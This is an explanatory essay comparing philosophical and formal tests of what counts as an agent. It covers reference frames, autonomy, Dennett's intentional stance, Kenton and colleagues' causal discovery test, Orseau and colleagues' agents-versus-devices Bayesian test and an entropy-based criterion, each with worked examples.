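The broken thermostat in the 2025 paper always sets the room to 20 degrees, so someone could say that its goal is a room at 20 degrees. If the boundary is around the thermostat alone, its command never varies, so it fails the adaptation condition no matter which changes we count. Suppose the command goes to a heater with its own temperature control, which burns more fuel on cold days. If the boundary includes the heater, the output varies with the weather, and a permissive frame would call the combined system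 an agent. Some verdicts therefore hold when one part of the frame changes but not when another does.

### Does needing a choice make the choice arbitrary?

Abel and colleagues call the choices arbitrary. This could mean that the system alone doesn't determine them, or that there is no good reason to prefer one to another. Their argument supports at most the first, weaker reading. A train passenger is at rest relative to her seat and moving relative to the track, but if she wants to know when she will arrive, she has a good reason to measure her speed relative to the track. Physicists also have exact rules for converting a speed from one frame to another, but nobody has yet provided such rules for agency.

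Barandiaran and colleagues reject even the weaker reading for individuality and norms. They agree that an observer can draw any boundary she likes, such as one around a desk, a lamp and a pen that she calls her workplace, but they argue that an agent must draw its own. If it needed an observer to draw it, the observer would be an agent too, and would need another observer to draw hers, and so on without end.

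They instead look for a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other, enables at least one other, and would run down if isolated from the rest. A living cell is such a network, because its reactions produce the membrane that keeps the reactions going. The system's norms come from what the network needs to continue. The system is an agent if it adjusts its interaction with the environment in ways that help maintain some of its own processes. Ordinary robots fail this test because their unity and standards of success come from designers and observers. However, the network need not be alive, and might consist of habits or patterns of brain activity.

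The regress threatens Abel and colleagues' view less than it seems to. A reference frame can be a written list of choices, and someone can apply the list without first proving that she is an agent. Barandiaran and colleagues' definition also leaves choices open. They accept that one body can contain autonomous networks at several scales, including its metabolism, immune system and brain activity, so someone has to decide which network to ask about. But once she has chosen a network, whether its processes sustain each other is not up to her. This is the best available argument that much of the frame can come from the system.

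*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) recounts a different objection. In 2016, McGregor criticised Barandiaran and colleagues' definition as hard to formalise, and proposed interpreting systems from the outside using Dennett's intentional stance.

### Dennett's criterion

Dennett suggested that we treat a system as an agent when doing so helps us predict what it will do. He described three stances an observer can take to predict a system's behavior, such as the moves of a chess program. An observer taking the physical stance uses the laws of physics and the state of the circuits. An observer taking the design stance uses what the program's parts are for, and assumes they work. An observer taking the intentional stance treats the program as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and so can predict that it will take an undefended queen without knowing anything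 about its code.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares mechanical and goal-based descriptions of three systems. Saying that a thrown stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola, whereas Newton's laws predict the path. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The policy network of the Go program AlphaGo just maps positions to moves, but a mechanical description of it is a huge list of numbers, which is much longer than "it wants to win at Go".

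Abel and colleagues suggest that researchers could formalise Dennett's idea as a principle for selecting frames. The principle would give a good reason to reject the permissive frame for the rock, since attributing a goal to the rock doesn't improve anyone's predictions. But whether attributing a goal is useful depends on who is predicting. Someone with unlimited computing power could predict the chess program from its circuits and would gain nothing by attributing goals to it. The principle makes the choice of frame less arbitrary, but only after someone has specified what they want to predict and with what resources.

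### A causal test

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, propose an experiment to identify agents. They hold that an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size for a pipe blocks the water perfectly, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right (D), which affects its position (X), which affects whether it gets the cheese (U):

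D → X → U

The floor is icy, so the mouse goes where it intended with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. The experimenter then changes one probability at a time and lets the mouse learn about the change over many trials.

| Cheese is on the right | Mouse goes where it intended | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | If it chooses left | Best choice |
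|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 75% | 0.7 | 0.3 | right |
| 10% | 75% | 0.3 | 0.7 | left |
| 90% | 25% | 0.3 | 0.7 | left |

If the mouse switches to the best choice in each row, its decision rule responds to both the cheese and the ice. Two more experiments show why:

- The experimenter makes the chance of cheese independent of the mouse's position. If the mouse now ignores changes to the ice, it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese.
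- The experimenter puts the mouse in a random square whatever it chooses. If it now ignores changes to the cheese, it had been adapting because of what its choice would bring about.

The test therefore labels D a decision and U the mouse's goal. A puddle also responds to its surroundings by freezing in cold weather, but it would do so even if freezing had no further effects, so the test doesn't count it as an agent.

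Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure identifies every decision and goal correctly under certain assumptions. The strongest assumption is that agents respond optimally to every change. The procedure can also fail when two agents share a goal. In one of their examples, it merges a person and the robot helping her into a single agent.

What counts as the decision and the goal depends on which variables the experimenter includes in the model. Suppose a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, a factory builds the thermometer, and its readings are either correct or not. If the model includes all three variables, the blueprint is the decision and correctness is the goal. Without the blueprint, building the thermometer becomes the decision. If the model includes the blueprint but not correctness, the goal is to produce a certain kind of thermometer. Kenton and colleagues consider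 all three descriptions reasonable and call the choice of variables a frame.

The number of agents can also depend on how detailed the model is. In some reinforcement learning programs, an actor chooses actions on the advice of a critic, which predicts their rewards. A detailed model contains two agents, because the actor aims to follow the advice and the critic aims to predict accurately. A coarser model contains one agent that aims for reward. Both models are accurate. But a detailed model that treats only the critic as an agent is wrong, and would suggest that the program isn't trying to influence its reward. So even after choosing a level of detail, the modeller can be wrong about which parts are agents.

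The modeller also has to decide whether to include the system's origins. If someone replaces a heater with a cooler, the thermostat still switches the cooler on when the room is cold, so the thermostat is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Similarly, a training process can be an agent even though the fixed policy it produces usually is not.

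Finally, she has to decide how the system finds out about a change. For example, the test can distinguish the planning robot from the hard-wired one only if an engineer edits the planner's stored model to reflect the change.

### Comparing an agent with a device

Orseau and colleagues' test needs no interventions. It compares how well two kinds of description predict a system's observed behaviour. A device description maps inputs directly to outputs, while an agent description specifies a goal and assumes that the system usually takes the best action for it. If each kind starts with a probability of one half, Bayes' rule gives

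P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

The test used a triangle that moves around a grid containing four coloured balloons. In this setting, a device responds only to its last move and whatever is in front of it, while an agent wants to reach one of the balloons but sometimes makes mistakes.

Suppose the triangle is in an empty corridor with only the magenta balloon ahead, and it moves right five times. Under the device description, all four directions are equally likely at first, and each move to the right makes the next one more likely:

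1/4 × 2/5 × 3/6 × 4/7 × 5/8 = 1/56

Under the agent description, there is a 1/4 chance that the triangle wants the magenta balloon. If it does, the chance of taking the best step starts at 1/2 and rises in a similar way:

1/4 × (1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 4/5 × 5/6) = 1/24

The probability that the triangle is an agent is therefore about 70%. The other three goals make almost no difference.

These odds follow from the likelihoods that Orseau and colleagues report for longer paths:

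| Path | Approximate odds |
|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | over 250 million to 1 for a device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 900 to 1 for an agent |
| Takes 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would do | 100,000 to 1 for an agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 12 to 1 for a device |

The agent description works well even for inefficient behaviour, as the blue balloon shows. But the result can depend heavily on which agents the observer considers. On another path, the triangle heads for one balloon and then changes course for another. The odds are about a trillion to one that it is a device if the observer assumes agents can't change their goals, but about 700 trillion to one that it is an agent if the observer assumes they can. The result also depends on the list of possible goals. In the corridor, listing 40 goals instead of four, with still only one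 ahead, would reduce the probability of an agent from 70% to about 20%.

An observer could try to avoid such lists by weighting all possible programs by length, as AIXI does. But a device program can include a planner and a goal, so it need only be a fixed amount longer than the agent description. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising programs that take a long time to run. They accept that the answer is subjective, and they subtitle their paper "A Relative Definition of Agency".

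Kenton and colleagues object that the Bayesian test depends only on what the system actually does, so it may wrongly classify the rock in the pipe as an agent. They add that it doesn't work well for a system with a single yes-or-no choice, because no goal can be much shorter than a description of the choice. Both objections are reasonable, but the test can at least be used when nobody can intervene on the system.

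### An information test

Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, use entropy to define agency. Write S for the state available to the system, A for its action and S′ for the next state. The system must meet three conditions:

- Choice: S does not fully determine A.
- Effect: A helps to predict S′, even for someone who already knows S.
- Predictive asymmetry: the uncertainty about S′ given S and A differs from the uncertainty about S and A given S′.

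A simulated double pendulum, whose motion can be chaotic, served as a comparison without actions. Its past and future states predicted each other about equally well, so the asymmetry was close to zero. For trained policies controlling a simulated running robot, the asymmetry was −0.56. The negative sign means that knowing the outcome leaves more uncertainty about the state and action that led to it than knowing the state and action leaves about the outcome.

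These conditions don't include having a goal, so a system can meet them even if few people would call it an agent. Suppose a fair coin toss determines whether a heater is on or off for each hour, regardless of the thermometer reading. The room is warm after an hour with the heater on and cold after an hour with it off. The thermometer reading leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the action, and the action determines the next temperature. That temperature reveals whether the heater was on, but not whether the room was warm before. The asymmetry is therefore 0 − 1 = −1 bit, and the heater meets all three conditions.

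The choice condition can also exclude systems that seem to be agents. If S contains everything a deterministic chess program uses to compute its move, S determines the move, so the program has no choice. The two-threshold thermostat has a choice if S is only the temperature, because the heating can be either on or off at 20 degrees, but not if S also includes the position of its relay.

In 168 trials with disturbances such as altered gravity or noisy sensors, Hafez and colleagues found that their measures detected 89% of the disturbances, while monitoring the reward detected 44%. This is useful for engineers, but it doesn't show that the three conditions distinguish agents from other systems.

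### Systems, or systems under a stated frame?

The formal tests make the necessary choices explicit but don't eliminate them. They can also give conflicting results for the same system, such as a trained policy that no longer learns.

| Test | Choices it needs | Is the fixed policy an agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues | causal variables, whether to include the system's origins, how it learns about changes | usually not, unless its training counts as part of the system |
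| Orseau and colleagues | inputs and outputs, possible goals and devices, their prior probabilities | yes, if a goal predicts its behaviour better than a device does |
| Hafez and colleagues | what counts as state, action and next state, and how finely to divide them | yes, for the policies they tested |

These answers are compatible if each includes its frame. "The policy would not adapt to new consequences" and "a goal is a good way to predict the policy" can both be true. They conflict only if each is taken as an answer to whether the policy is an agent regardless of frame.

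*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) goes some way towards making the frame a formal object. Its definition of an agent applies only after someone has specified five things:

- what counts as outside the system
- which large-scale patterns count as objects
- how far ahead to look for the effects of actions
- over what period an object must remain stable
- what policy maintains the object

The last item matters because many objects persist only if something maintains them. A can-collecting robot might count as a stable object if it is allowed to recharge, but not if it has to search until its battery runs out. The paper compares systems only when these choices match. This meets Abel and colleagues' request for a more precise account of frames, but it doesn't determine which frame to use.

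A standard model of the agent should therefore describe a system under a stated frame. How much of the frame to state depends on the claim. An agent function needs only a boundary and an interface, so we can prove theorems about memory or regret without agreeing on which goals are meaningful. A claim that a system pursues a goal of its own needs the rest of the frame as well. Similarly, someone has to choose the states of an MDP before anyone can calculate an optimal policy, and a poor choice can make the result useless, but the MDP is still a standard model of the environment.
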